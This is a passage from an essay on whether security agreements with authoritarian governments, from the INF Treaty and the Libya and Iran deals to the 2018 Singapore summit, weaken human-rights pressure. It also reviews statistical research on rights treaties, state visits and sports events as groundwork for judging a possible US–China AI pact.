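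This sale did more to entrench the regime than any toast or photograph in 1972, regardless of what anyone thought of the Chinese government. But the report that persuaded Christopher existed only because the two countries had exchanged embassies. The rapprochement gave American officials a reason to keep quiet about repression, but also much better information about it.

Cohen cites a press report that in 1987, during another crackdown on intellectuals, Deng assured colleagues that the outside world cared little how China treated its critics. His example was Wei, whose imprisonment had ended the democracy movement without much outcry abroad. The remark reached the newspapers second hand, but if it is accurate, it is rare direct evidence for the critics' claim that weak outside pressure after one arrest made Deng more willing to order others.

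Repression as a whole had nevertheless fallen a long way since 1972. Deng's government admitted that many of the 1.13 million convictions of the Cultural Revolution had been unjust, and it released and rehabilitated large numbers of people. Mao's death in 1976 explains this much better than the Shanghai Communiqué does. Nor does the communiqué explain Wei's arrest, since Deng had enough reason of his own to silence a man who called him a dictator. The relationship with Washington did affect the consequences Deng faced for the arrest.

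Wei never became as famous as Sakharov or Havel. The journalist Hertsgaard (1997) wrote in *A Shining Moral Hero Abandoned in the Dark* that Wei would have been a household name if he had "chosen his enemies more cleverly."

### The price of a signature

In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of people, and perhaps many more, while clearing protesters from central Beijing. The United States and Europe stopped selling arms to China and suspended official visits, but President George H. W. Bush secretly sent his national security adviser to Beijing within a month. From 1990 Western governments tried almost every year to get the UN Commission on Human Rights to criticize China.

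This pressure differed from a private request by one government to another. Kent's *States Monitoring States* (2001) summarizes research that found bilateral pressure on human rights less effective than multilateral pressure. Beijing evidently disliked the Geneva resolutions, because it worked hard to get rid of them.

In 1998 China promised to sign the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty that Charter 77 had quoted against the Czechoslovak government, and invited Mary Robinson, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, to visit. Neither the United States nor the European Union then put forward a resolution criticizing China's human-rights record. Britain had led the Europeans in dropping it, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Signs Human Rights Treaty* (1998). China signed the covenant on 5 October, the day before Prime Minister Tony Blair was due in Beijing.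 As Human Rights Watch pointed out, Beijing had already offered both the signature and the invitation before the West accepted them as concessions.

A government that signs the covenant takes on its full obligations only when it ratifies it. Sidney Jones of Human Rights Watch told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that China was violating almost every article of the covenant. On 21 December, eleven weeks after the signature, the U.S. State Department (*Text*, 1998) deplored sentences of 13 years for Xu Wenli and 11 for Wang Youcai, and a reported long sentence for Qin Yongmin. The three had tried to register an opposition party. Xu had already spent twelve years in prison for editing one of the unofficial journals of the Democracy Wall period. Human Rights Watch (2000) told Congress that controls had tightened from late 1998 and were still tightening a year and a half later.

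Western governments had meanwhile replaced public criticism with private talks on human rights. Outsiders could not tell whether these talks put any pressure on Beijing, because their content was secret. Many governments also shifted their attention from individual prisoners to programs for training judges and reforming prisons.

So a human-rights text can also weaken outside pressure. China's signature of the covenant came with no review meeting like the one at Belgrade, and it helped end the closest equivalent, the annual discussion in Geneva. A state that ratifies the covenant must report to a UN committee of experts, but China has never ratified it.

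Rosemary Foot's *Rights Beyond Borders* (2000) is more hopeful about the longer run. Foot, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, traced how campaigners, governments and UN bodies pressed China after 1989, and asked why its participation in human-rights institutions had advanced but stopped at a certain stage. Merle Goldman, a historian of Chinese dissent, said in a comment quoted by Powell's that, as a result, China had gradually accepted universal human-rights norms but had not yet implemented them. The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1975, when it signed Principle VII with no plans to carry it out. Foot's book left open whether Chinese citizens could make use of their government's acceptance of these norms.

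### Charter 08

Some of them tried ten years later. In December 2008 Chinese writers, lawyers and other citizens published Charter 08, a program for free elections, independent courts and an end to one-party rule. Perry Link, who translated it for The New York Review of Books as *China's Charter 08* (2009), wrote in his introduction that they had written it "in conscious admiration" of Charter 77. More than two thousand people had signed by the time his translation appeared, compared with the 240 who first signed Charter 77, but China's population was almost ninety times as large as Czechoslovakia's had been.

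*Charter 08 (Chinese and English Text)* (2008), which the Congressional-Executive Commission on China has put online, opens by marking sixty years since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, thirty since Democracy Wall, and ten since China signed the covenant. It later complains that the covenant and similar promises have had little effect in practice. Charter 77 had been able to cite a ratified treaty, but China had only signed the covenant. Charter 08 was also much bolder because it asked for a different system, while Charter 77 had asked a government to obey its own laws.

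Police detained Liu Xiaobo, a literary critic who had helped draft and promote Charter 08, on 8 December 2008, shortly before its publication. On Christmas Day 2009 a Beijing court sentenced him to eleven years for inciting subversion, citing the charter as evidence. Western diplomats waited outside the courthouse because the authorities would not let them in. The Czechoslovak Communists had avoided a trial over the text of Charter 77.

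In 2010 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave Liu the Peace Prize. Beijing froze political relations with Norway for six years, although the Norwegian government doesn't choose the winner. To end the freeze and resume trade talks, Norway declared in December 2016 that it attached great importance to China's "core interests" and would not support actions that undermined them. Liu died in custody the following July. No security pact was involved, but a democracy made the concession this time, which shows how much the bargaining position had changed since Moscow accepted human-rights language in 1975 to get the Helsinki summit.

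### Inspectors at Votkinsk

The Soviet Union also made agreements limited to security during these years. Reagan and Gorbachev signed one of them, the INF Treaty, in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and did not mention human rights. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles by the middle of 1991.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had more intrusive verification terms than any Moscow had previously accepted in a treaty with Washington. Inspectors could visit missile bases at short notice, count what was there, and watch the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. About thirty Americans moved to Votkinsk, a town in the Urals closed to foreigners, and checked vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile as they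 left the missile plant. Soviet inspectors did the same outside a plant in Magna, Utah.

The INF Treaty partly addressed Sakharov's old worry about Soviet secrecy by opening missile plants to inspectors. The inspectors had no right to ask about anything else, and their presence at the Votkinsk plant did not directly help a prisoner in a camp fifty kilometers away.

Sakharov, the best-known Soviet dissident, nevertheless wanted a treaty of this kind. In February 1987, two months after Gorbachev let him return from exile, he told an international forum in Moscow that the Soviet government should stop making missile cuts conditional on American limits on missile defense. Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles two weeks later. Other advisers had urged the same step, so Sakharov may not have been decisive. He did not ask for human-rights terms in the arms agreement, though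 he still pressed Gorbachev to release the remaining political prisoners.

Repression eased in the years around the treaty. Most of the well-known political prisoners had gone home by the end of 1988, and Jewish emigration rose from under 1,000 in 1986 to more than 70,000 in 1989. The order of events suggests that this opening led to inspection rather than resulted from it. The first big releases came in early 1987, before the treaty existed, and a leadership that had decided to tolerate more openness found inspectors easier to accept. The Helsinki process also contributed. The disarmament conference that Moscow had won at Madrid met in Stockholm and in September 1986 produced an agreement under which the Soviet Union first accepted compulsory inspections of military activity on its own soil.

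The INF Treaty had no human-rights terms, but Reagan's officials put human rights on the agenda of every summit and brought lists of names. Two days before the signing, about 200,000 people marched in Washington for Soviet Jews. When Reagan went to Moscow in May 1988 to exchange the ratification documents, he invited nearly a hundred dissidents and people who had been denied permission to emigrate to the American ambassador's residence. This annoyed Gorbachev's officials, but the treaty still entered into force.

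That is good evidence that a government can get a security agreement without keeping quiet about prisoners. But the Soviet leader at the time badly wanted the agreement and was already releasing people, so it is weaker evidence of how a more hostile leader would react.

### Bush in Kyiv

Critics of détente feared that a democracy would begin to protect its treaty partner, and START I at first looks like a clear example. Bush and Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991, after nine years of negotiation. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by agreed rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The reductions were to take seven years, on the assumption that the Soviet Union would still exist to carry them out.

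The next day Bush flew to Kyiv, where a movement for Ukrainian independence was gaining strength, and addressed the republic's parliament. He praised Gorbachev's reforms and said that freedom was not the same as independence. He said Americans would not help people who promoted a "suicidal nationalism based upon ethnic hatred." Ivan Drach, the poet who led Rukh, the main independence movement, said Bush had come as "a messenger for Gorbachev." The columnist William Safire named the address the "Chicken Kiev" speech.

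Bush had reasons besides the treaty to say what he did, although the timing makes the treaty look responsible. War had broken out in Yugoslavia that summer after two of its republics declared independence. Gorbachev had let Germany reunite inside NATO and had backed the American war against Iraq. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which gave Washington a stake in Soviet stability. American officials would have worried about who controlled those warheads even without the treaty. START grew out of the same worry and at most added to it.

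Washington still objected to Soviet repression despite its stake in security agreements with Moscow. In January 1991, Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius while trying to crush Lithuania's independence movement. Bush protested and then postponed a summit planned for February, officially because of the Gulf War and unfinished work on START.

American support did not keep the Soviet Union together. Hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev on 19 August and failed, Ukraine declared independence on 24 August, and more than 90 percent of Ukrainian voters confirmed it on 1 December. Washington recognized Ukraine on 25 December, less than five months after Bush's speech. START survived the Soviet collapse because Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed in May 1992 to take over the Soviet obligations, and it entered into force in 1994.

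The Kyiv case therefore partly supports the critics. Washington, worried about nuclear weapons, did speak up for its partner's survival, and the people seeking independence had good reason to resent that. But its statements had little effect on events, and it dropped them once they no longer matched the facts.

### Libya

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced on 19 December 2003 that he would give up his chemical and nuclear weapons programs, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Inspectors removed the nuclear equipment within weeks. In return, the United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. British Prime Minister Tony Blair shook Gaddafi's hand in a tent outside Tripoli, and Western oil companies returned to Libya.

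Fathi al-Jahmi, a former provincial governor, had been in prison since 2002 for calling for free elections. Gaddafi's government released him in March 2004 after the American senator Joe Biden asked it to. Al-Jahmi repeated his demands in interviews with Arabic television stations, and within about two weeks security agents detained him again. He died in 2009, still effectively a prisoner. As with the Soviet Jews, a private request had obtained a favor, but this time the government took it back.

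Other opponents fared worse because of the new friendship. In March 2004 the CIA, with help from British intelligence, delivered Abdel Hakim Belhaj and his pregnant wife to Tripoli. Belhaj, who had led an armed Islamist group against Gaddafi, says his jailers tortured him. After rebels captured Tripoli in 2011, Human Rights Watch found a letter in the abandoned office of Gaddafi's intelligence chief. A British intelligence officer who had helped negotiate the weapons deal had written it to congratulate the Libyans on Belhaj's arrival, and he called the help "the least we could do for you." The British government apologized to the couple in 2018.

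The Libyan weapons deal did not require officials to cooperate against dissidents and militants. They did so after learning to trust each other through their work on the centrifuges, and partly for counterterrorism reasons that would have existed without the deal. This cooperation is still a more serious finding than anything about Blair's handshake with Gaddafi.

Libya's government did ease repression a little in other respects, abolishing a special political court in 2005 and releasing more than a hundred political prisoners in 2006. In 2011, Gaddafi's forces attacked protesters, and the governments that had made the deal with him bombed his army until rebels overthrew and killed him. The deal had not made Western governments willing to protect him. North Korean officials have cited his fate ever since as a reason to keep their weapons.

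### What Iranians expected in 2015

On 2 April 2015 Iran and six major powers announced the outline of an agreement to limit Iran's nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. According to Global Voices' *How 8 Prominent Iranians Think a Nuclear Deal Will Impact Human Rights* (2015), people celebrating in the streets of Tehran that night chanted, "Our next agreement will be on our civil rights!" President Hassan Rouhani had promised in his 2013 campaign to free political prisoners but had mostly not done so.

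Before the final deal in July 2015, the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran asked Iranians a question that critics of such agreements usually answer for them. Between 13 May and 2 June, interviewers put the same five questions to 28 people inside the country for the group's report, *High Hopes, Tempered Expectations* (2015). The interviewees included writers, lawyers, journalists, former members of parliament and relatives of prisoners.

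All 28 wanted the agreement. They all thought that failure would be catastrophic, bringing more poverty, more repression and possibly war. They disagreed about what success would bring:

| Expectation if the deal succeeded | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|
| Economic gains | 71 percent |
| Better chances of political and cultural reform | 61 percent |
| No improvement in political or cultural freedom | 36 percent |
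| Any economic gains would reach only the rich and well connected | 25 percent |

Mohammad Saleh Nikbakht, a lawyer who defended political prisoners, expected a nuclear deal to bring more freedom. He disagreed with people who believed that less foreign pressure would mean more pressure at home. The novelist Reza Khandan thought Rouhani was using the nuclear talks as an excuse to put off human rights. Another author, Jamal Mirsadeghi, expected only the state's finances to improve, since the Revolutionary Guards and their militia "live with oil money." Sakharov had a similar worry about outside resources. Mirsadeghi was in a group whose members all wanted the deal anyway.

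The sample was small, and the group chose people for their influence, so the percentages don't describe Iranians in general. Of the 44 people it approached, 16 would not speak on the record because of security fears. Everyone it approached for a similar study a year earlier had agreed. Those who refused may have been more pessimistic. It would also have been hard for anyone speaking by name from Tehran to say that the agreement would strengthen a regime they wanted to see fall. But several interviewees harshly criticized Rouhani and the Revolutionary Guards, which suggests that they were not just saying what was safe.

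The skeptics were more accurate about the first year. The Iran Primer's *No Improvement in Human Rights* reports that Freedom House, an American organization that rates political freedom, gave Iran 6 out of 7, where 7 is the worst, for both political rights and civil liberties in 2015. The scores had not changed since 1998. Hardliners in the judiciary and the Revolutionary Guards blocked reform, as many of the 28 had predicted. In January 2016, on the day the main sanctions ended, Iran did another favor to individuals by freeing the American journalist Jason Rezaian and several other prisoners in an exchange.

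The United States and the European Union lifted only their nuclear-related sanctions. They kept separate lists of Iranian officials sanctioned for human-rights abuses, and the EU renewed its list every year. Governments that sign a narrow agreement can still speak out on other subjects, provided that negotiators keep other sanctions out of the deal.

The deal did not last long enough for a fair test. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. In November 2019 Iranian security forces killed at least 300 people in a few days while putting down protests over fuel prices. This fits the interviewees' prediction that the deal's failure would bring more repression, but Iranian governments had also killed protesters in 2009, before the deal existed. Repression was still growing in autumn 2026, when 46 states condemned Iran's use of the death penalty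 at the UN Human Rights Council, according to the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran.

### Singapore, 2018

Trump and Kim Jong Un signed a joint statement in Singapore on 12 June 2018. Trump committed to unspecified security guarantees, and Kim committed to work toward the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula." The statement included no timetable or verification measures. Kim became the first North Korean leader to meet a sitting American president, and he gave up nothing irreversible in return. Earlier that year, he had released three American prisoners.

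North Korea had no open dissidents to ask. Thae Yong-ho, a diplomat who defected in 2016, warned before the summit that Kim would not really disarm and that North Korea would end up as a nuclear power disguised as a non-nuclear state.

The clearest effect was weaker outside pressure on North Korea over human rights. In January 2018 Trump introduced a North Korean defector to Congress as a witness to the regime's cruelty. In June he told an interviewer that Kim was tough and that other people had done bad things too. The UN Security Council had met every December from 2014 to 2017 to discuss North Korean human rights. In 2018 the United States could not find enough votes for a meeting, and in 2019 it declined to support one. The Council did not hold another public meeting on the subject until August 2023, more than four years after the nuclear talks collapsed in Hanoi.

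There is no sign that repression declined. In 2020 North Korea passed a law under which people can be executed for distributing South Korean films. The lost meetings probably made little difference to a government this isolated, and far less than the pandemic, during which it sealed its borders. Still, of all the agreements here, this one produced the least safety in return for silence about human rights.

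### A treaty that requires surveillance

Russia proposed the UN Convention against Cybercrime over the objections of the United States and most of Europe, and the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, where more than sixty states signed it, including China, Russia, Britain and many members of the European Union. It will enter into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification.

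Some campaigners pointed out that Vietnam, the host, imprisons people for what they post online. But groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected mainly to what the treaty requires. Each party must give its police the legal power to search computers, seize data, and collect some communications as they happen. It must be able to order people who know how a system works to help investigators get into it. Parties must also help each other gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime," which the treaty defines as an offense punishable by at least four years in prison, whether or not anyone used a computer to commit it.

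Many dictatorships punish criticism of the government with four years or more in prison. If a lawyer who published the names of political prisoners kept her files with a company abroad, her government could use the treaty to ask for them.

The treaty contains safeguards, so it is not thin in the strict sense. One article rules out any interpretation that would permit the suppression of free expression and other rights, and during the negotiations a large majority voted down Iran's attempt to delete it. A government may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for her political opinions, or if the act is not a crime under its own law. A democracy would probably refuse to hand over the lawyer's files on those grounds, but another dictatorship could choose to help. Inside the country that wants to prosecute her, the safeguards depend largely on domestic law and on judges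 the government controls.

Defenders reply that authoritarian governments already have these powers and do not need a treaty to spy on their own citizens. This is largely true of China and Russia, but less true of poorer states whose police lack equipment and training, because the treaty also encourages richer parties to supply both. It is too early to know how governments will use the treaty. Unlike a handshake, though, it has specific terms that critics can dispute, and a state can seek to narrow a clause or refuse to sign until it is narrowed.

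## Since 2002: statistical studies of treaties, summits and dictatorships

Nobody can observe how the prisoners would have fared without Libya's weapons deal or the INF Treaty. Statistical studies try to get around this by comparing many governments that signed a treaty or met an American president with others that did not. Most of the treaty studies examine human-rights treaties, which are nearly the opposite of a thin pact. The summit studies come closer to addressing what the critics of détente feared.

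### Do rights treaties restrain dictators?

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, the legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2002) compared what 166 countries promised with what they did over nearly forty years, in five areas of human-rights law. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally behaved better than those that had not, but breaches were common. In a summary for general readers, Hathaway wrote that members of the Convention against Torture differed very little, on average, from other countries in how much they tortured. She named China as one of the members responsible for horrific abuses.

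A comparison like this says little about causes. Sweden ratified the convention and does not torture people, but it wasn't torturing them before.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, scored repression in 153 countries for each year from 1976 to 1999, using a five-level scale based mainly on the State Department's human-rights reports. They then estimated how the score varied with how many of six core United Nations treaties the government had ratified and how many international nongovernmental organizations its citizens belonged to. They controlled for wealth, trade, population, democracy and past repression.

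The table gives their estimates of the chance that an average autocracy is at the middle level of the scale, "widespread repression," where political imprisonment is extensive and political killings may be common.

| Citizens' links to international organizations | No treaties | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 36% | 41% | 46% |
| Average | 28% | 33% | 37% | 42% |
| Strong | 24% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

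Governments that had ratified more treaties tended to be more repressive, while those with more links to international civil society tended to be less so. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises." They argue that a government risks little by ratifying, because nobody enforces the treaties, and that it gains a respectable reputation, which makes it harder for outsiders to put pressure on it. But the treaties also help establish standards that campaigners can hold any government to, including one that never ratified. They note that Daniel Thomas had made a similar argument about the Final Act.

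The evidence for the harmful half of the paradox, that ratification increases repression, is weaker than the evidence for the helpful half, that citizens' membership in foreign organizations reduces it. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui acknowledge that they cannot tell whether ratifying encouraged repression or whether governments ratified when they were already becoming more repressive. When they allowed for differences between years, the estimated harm fell by about half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated benefit of membership held up in that test, but a government that lets its citizens join foreign organizations is probably less repressive to begin with, and controlling for democracy and past repression may not remove all of that difference.

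The year might matter so much because the people who write the yearly reports have become stricter, as the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). They look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count more acts as abuse, so a country whose police behaved identically in 1979 and 1999 could get a worse score in 1999. Governments were also ratifying more treaties over the same period, so a stricter standard would make ratification look harmful even if it had no effect.

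Fariss built a model that allows for changes over time in the standard used to score repression. As a baseline, he used records of killings, which he assumed had not been affected by the same changes. His corrected scores showed that repression had declined over the years and that members of the Convention against Torture scored better than nonmembers. These results depend on his assumption about the records, which could be wrong if researchers have also become better at finding old massacres.

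Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had a similar concern, that ratifying the convention might attract scrutiny. They counted the words on torture in State Department reports on 15 countries three years before each ratified, in the year it ratified, and three years after, and found no systematic increase. This is some evidence against the idea, but the sample is small for detecting a slow change in how officials judge every country.

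Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), studied where treaties work rather than whether they work on average. She found effects mainly in countries that were partly democratic or changing. People in a stable democracy have less need of the treaty, while people in a stable dictatorship have no independent court to take it to and risk prison for organizing around it. People in countries between these extremes have both a reason to use the treaty and some means of doing so. However, a government in transition may both ratify a treaty and release prisoners because it is already changing. Simmons tried to correct for this statistically, but no such correction is complete.

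The evidence that human rights treaties make dictators worse has not held up well. There is better evidence that these treaties do little in settled dictatorships, and China is one.

### Why torturers sign

In *Political Institutions and Human Rights* (2008), James Vreeland found that dictatorships that practice torture are more likely to join the Convention against Torture than those that do not. He argued that where one party controls everything, few people dare to defy it, so the police torture fewer people. Where a dictator tolerates several parties, more people defy the government and are tortured, but the parties also have enough influence to win small concessions, such as signing the convention. This does not explain why China and the Soviet Union, the two governments that matter most here, ratified the convention in the 1980s, since both were one-party states.

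*Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (2011), by James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff, argues that dictators sign to show their opponents that they will do whatever is necessary to stay in power. The convention requires its members to prosecute or extradite torturers found on their territory. Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, faced this risk when British police arrested him in London in 1998. A dictator who signs and then keeps torturing therefore puts himself in more danger if he loses power. Hollyer and Rosendorff predicted that dictators who signed would face less opposition and last longer in office, and their data supported this.

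If that is right, signing a treaty can entrench a regime by frightening people rather than winning them over. But the data would look the same if signing had no effect. A dictator who is confident he will die in office has no reason to fear a treaty that could only hurt him in exile. Confident dictators would therefore sign more readily, and they would last longer because their confidence was justified.

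### How selection can imitate an effect

Social scientists call this problem selection. It affects every study of agreements between governments, because governments choose which agreements to join and with whom. An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be.

Suppose that 100 of 200 dictatorships are secure and the other 100 are shaky, and that 10 percent of the secure regimes and 40 percent of the shaky ones will fall within five years. Suppose also that democracies prefer partners who will last long enough to keep their word, so 80 of the secure regimes sign an agreement but only 20 of the shaky ones do, and that the agreement has no effect on any regime's survival.

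Among the 100 signatories, 16 regimes fall (8 secure and 8 shaky). Among the 100 that did not sign, 34 fall (2 secure and 32 shaky). Signing appears to cut the risk of collapse by more than half, although it has no effect.

Selection can also bias the result in the opposite direction. If shaky regimes are more likely to sign because they need foreign help, the same arithmetic gives 34 collapses among the signatories and 16 among the others, and a researcher might conclude that agreements bring dictators down. Controlling for factors such as wealth and protests helps only if the controls capture what the governments knew when they chose whether to sign.

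### What a presidential visit is worth

The strongest evidence that standing abroad keeps rulers in power comes from *State Visits and Leader Survival* (Malis and Smith 2020). Malis and Smith compared every meeting between an American president and a foreign leader from 1960 to 2013, in the United States or the leader's own country, with the careers of 1,156 leaders, 955 of whom lost office. In a year with a visit, a leader's risk of removal was 51 to 70 percent lower, depending on the kind of visit and the statistical model. For irregular removals such as coups, their estimates imply a drop of around 80 percent, though only 182 of these occurred.

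In their explanation, a meeting with the American president can deter a coup even if nobody thinks better of the ruler for it. Suppose a general would gain δ from a successful coup and lose κ from a failed one. He should attempt it only if he thinks his chance of success is greater than κ/(δ + κ). If failure is four times as bad as success is good, that threshold is 80 percent. Suppose he puts his chance at 85 percent, then sees the president shaking the ruler's hand. The president has intelligence agencies and little free time, and would not want to be photographed with a ruler who is about to fall. The general infers that the president has information suggesting the ruler will survive, lowers his estimate to 75 percent, and does not attempt the coup.

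The president makes a similar calculation. He wants a concession, perhaps a trade deal or a vote at the United Nations, that the ruler can deliver only by staying in power. A visit takes up his time, and it embarrasses him if the ruler falls. He will therefore visit rulers he expects to last, so the general can infer from a visit that the president expects this ruler to last.

But if presidents visit rulers they expect to last, visited rulers will last longer whether or not anyone is deterred. Malis and Smith give examples of presidents choosing this way. American presidents met Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua four times between 1967 and 1971. They stopped meeting him once his position weakened, but kept sending him aid until he was overthrown in 1979. Barack Obama did not meet Hosni Mubarak during the Egyptian protests of 2011, but that May he received King Abdullah of Jordan, who also faced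 large protests and survived them. Malis and Smith's earlier theoretical paper, *A global game of diplomacy* (2019), had distinguished this selection from the effect of visits on opponents, who are discouraged by what they learn from them.

They offer several reasons to think that selection doesn't fully explain the link between visits and survival. If presidents were merely good at picking survivors, the link should weaken in unstable countries, where survival is hardest to predict. It appeared to be stronger there, although only two of the four estimates were statistically clear. The link was also strongest for leaders whose human-rights records the State Department criticized most. Their theory is that a president would visit such a leader only if he thought dealing with that leader was unavoidable. A separate test gave consistent results. It used the shift in presidents' priorities between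 their first and second terms, which has little to do with how secure any particular foreign leader is.

The argument from instability is weaker than it looks, because the gap would also be larger in unstable countries if presidents simply chose to visit leaders who were likely to survive. In a calm country nearly every leader survives, so a president who picks well cannot do much better than chance. In an unstable country, good intelligence helps a president pick the survivors. The yearly data are also a problem, because a leader overthrown in February has had two months in which to receive a visit, while one who survives the year has had twelve. That difference alone would make visits and survival correlate to some extent.

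A reasonable reading is that visits help rulers to survive, by less than 51 to 70 percent. How much less is hard to say.

The result also fits some dictatorships better than others. The sample includes democracies, and the study measures the removal of leaders rather than the fall of regimes, so China's planned handover from Hu Jintao to Xi Jinping counts as a removal even though the Communist Party stayed firmly in power. In Malis and Smith's theory, a visit also matters most when it is unexpected. American and Chinese presidents meet often, so a discontented Chinese general would learn very little from another summit, while a North Korean general would have learned a good deal more from Kim Jong Un's meeting with Donald Trump in 2018.

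None of this is evidence about domestic legitimacy, since the general in the example may despise the ruler as much as he did before.

### Opinion abroad

Summits may also improve a dictator's standing with the foreign public. Dartmouth's *Study* (2021) describes research showing that the public events around a national leader's high-level visit raise approval of that leader's performance among people in the host country. A Chinese president who came to Washington to sign an AI agreement might therefore become a little more popular with Americans, though this would not necessarily change how the American government treats him.

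Prestige events sometimes achieve even less. For *What do dictatorships get from hosting sports events?*, Gläßel, Scharpf and Edwards surveyed more than 2,000 Germans shortly before the 2022 soccer World Cup in Qatar and again just after it opened, before Germany had played a match that could affect people's mood. The opening ceremony did not improve opinions of Qatar's influence, technology or treatment of workers. Of the questions about Qatar itself, answers improved only on the situation of women.

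Respondents did become more skeptical of German reporting on Qatar and more opposed to boycotts of authoritarian hosts. This matters for outside pressure because a democracy's officials will find it harder to raise a prisoner's case if their own voters have come to see such complaints as hypocritical. But the survey covered only a few days in one country, and with so many questions, some answers would have changed by chance. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the ceremony from that of other news that week.

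### Before the cameras arrive

The same three researchers had already studied how hosting affects people inside a dictatorship. Argentina's military junta, which seized power in March 1976 and murdered thousands of its opponents, hosted the World Cup in June 1978. It wanted good publicity, but visiting foreign journalists might find out about the murders. Scharpf, Gläßel and Edwards (2022), in *International Sports Events and Repression in Autocracies*, used the truth commission's later records to track the junta's disappearances and killings day by day in about 500 districts.

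They found that repression rose in the host cities in the weeks before the tournament, dropped during it, and rose again after the journalists left. In estimates for two-week periods, the increases before and after were each about three times the size of the dip. Repression also became more covert as the tournament approached, and the pattern was sharpest around the hotels reserved for the foreign press. The attacks that continued during the tournament followed the journalists' working hours. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Dictatorships use sporting events as a smokescreen for political repression* (2022), the security forces struck while the press was busy covering matches.

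Selection is less of a problem here than in the research on visits. The organizers chose the host cities in December 1974, more than a year before the junta took power, so the junta did not pick them with repression in mind. Scharpf and colleagues also checked whether dissidents had moved to the host cities and drawn police there. They mapped 266 union and worker protests and found that, if anything, protest had shifted away from the host cities as the tournament approached.

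The study's main weakness is that it covers only five host cities, including the capital, Buenos Aires. In some tests that compared similar districts and left out the capital, the results pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant. The study also covers only one dictatorship. Scharpf and colleagues add a graph of the Africa Cup of Nations from 1945 to 2020, in which average repression in host countries jumps in the year before the tournament, but the graph doesn't compare them with countries that did not host.

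The study gives some support to both critics and defenders of détente. The junta abducted people in preparation for the prestigious World Cup, but repression fell while foreigners were watching. Both effects should be smaller for a summit to sign a pact, which brings fewer reporters and lasts only two or three days. Anyone planning a summit in an authoritarian capital should still ask human-rights groups whether people disappeared in the month before it.

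### Organizations run by dictatorships

A pact may create a permanent organization, and some organizations help their members stay in power. In *Stabilizing Authoritarian Rule*, Cottiero and Haggard (2022) studied regional bodies dominated by autocracies. They argue that these bodies aim to stop democracy from spreading across borders and to protect their members from democratic challengers. They found that countries in more deeply authoritarian organizations tended to become more autocratic. In the published version, they also examined 29 of the most authoritarian organizations and found that these did things that harm democracy.

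The second step is valuable because selection bias could easily explain the result of the first. A ruler who plans to abolish term limits may well join an organization of rulers who have already abolished theirs, but his country would have become more autocratic even if he hadn't joined. Evidence of what the organizations do makes it more plausible that membership itself contributes. For example, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, which includes China and Russia, keeps shared records on people its members accuse of terrorism, separatism and extremism, terms those governments apply broadly.

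An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not be a body of this kind, because a democracy would have written half of it. The finding would become relevant if many more governments later joined, most of them authoritarian, and the authoritarian members gained control of the pact's staff and agenda.

### How much carries over to a security pact

Some of these results depend on features that a thin pact lacks. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think that ratifying a rights treaty can shield a government because it appears to certify the government's conduct toward its own people, which an agreement about AI does not do. A government could still use the pact to deflect criticism, as Washington's silence after the Singapore summit suggests, but it would do so by asking its partner to keep quiet for the sake of the agreement rather than by claiming to have met a standard. The signal that Hollyer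 and Rosendorff describe would also disappear. Breaking a limit on computing power does not expose a dictator to arrest in London, so his opponents learn nothing from his signing one about how hard he will fight to stay in power.

A narrow AI pact would also lack the benefits of human rights treaties, because it would contain no rights promises for critics to quote. Even if it contained such promises, Simmons's finding suggests that critics would need more freedom than China allows to quote them.

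The record of broken rights treaties is also a poor guide to whether a dictatorship would keep a security pact. Other members of the Convention against Torture lose nothing directly when a government tortures its own citizens, and few of them will do much to stop it. But a government that secretly builds a banned missile endangers its treaty partner, which then has strong reason to look for the missile and respond in kind. The Soviet Union broke its human rights promises under Principle VII during the same years that it stayed within SALT I's limits on missile launchers.

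Malis and Smith's result applies best to AI pacts because it concerns the meeting rather than the text, so it would hold for a summit on any subject. But governments can sign a pact without a summit by sending ambassadors or ministers, and a dictator's opponents learn much less from a minister's signature than from a summit.

Researchers will not be able to repeat these studies on AI pacts. Only a handful of countries can build the most dangerous systems, so there may never be more than a few pacts to study, and their signatories will have been chosen for their computing power.

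## 2023 to 2026: AI agreements with China and the objections to them

China and the United States have more computing power than any other countries, but they have agreed on very little about AI. By late November 2026 they had signed one declaration alongside other governments, published one sentence about nuclear weapons, begun a series of talks, and promised each other a channel for reporting accidents. They also had an unpublished understanding about military AI. None of this limits what either country may build, so critics and defenders are arguing about steps toward a survival pact rather than a pact itself.

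### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

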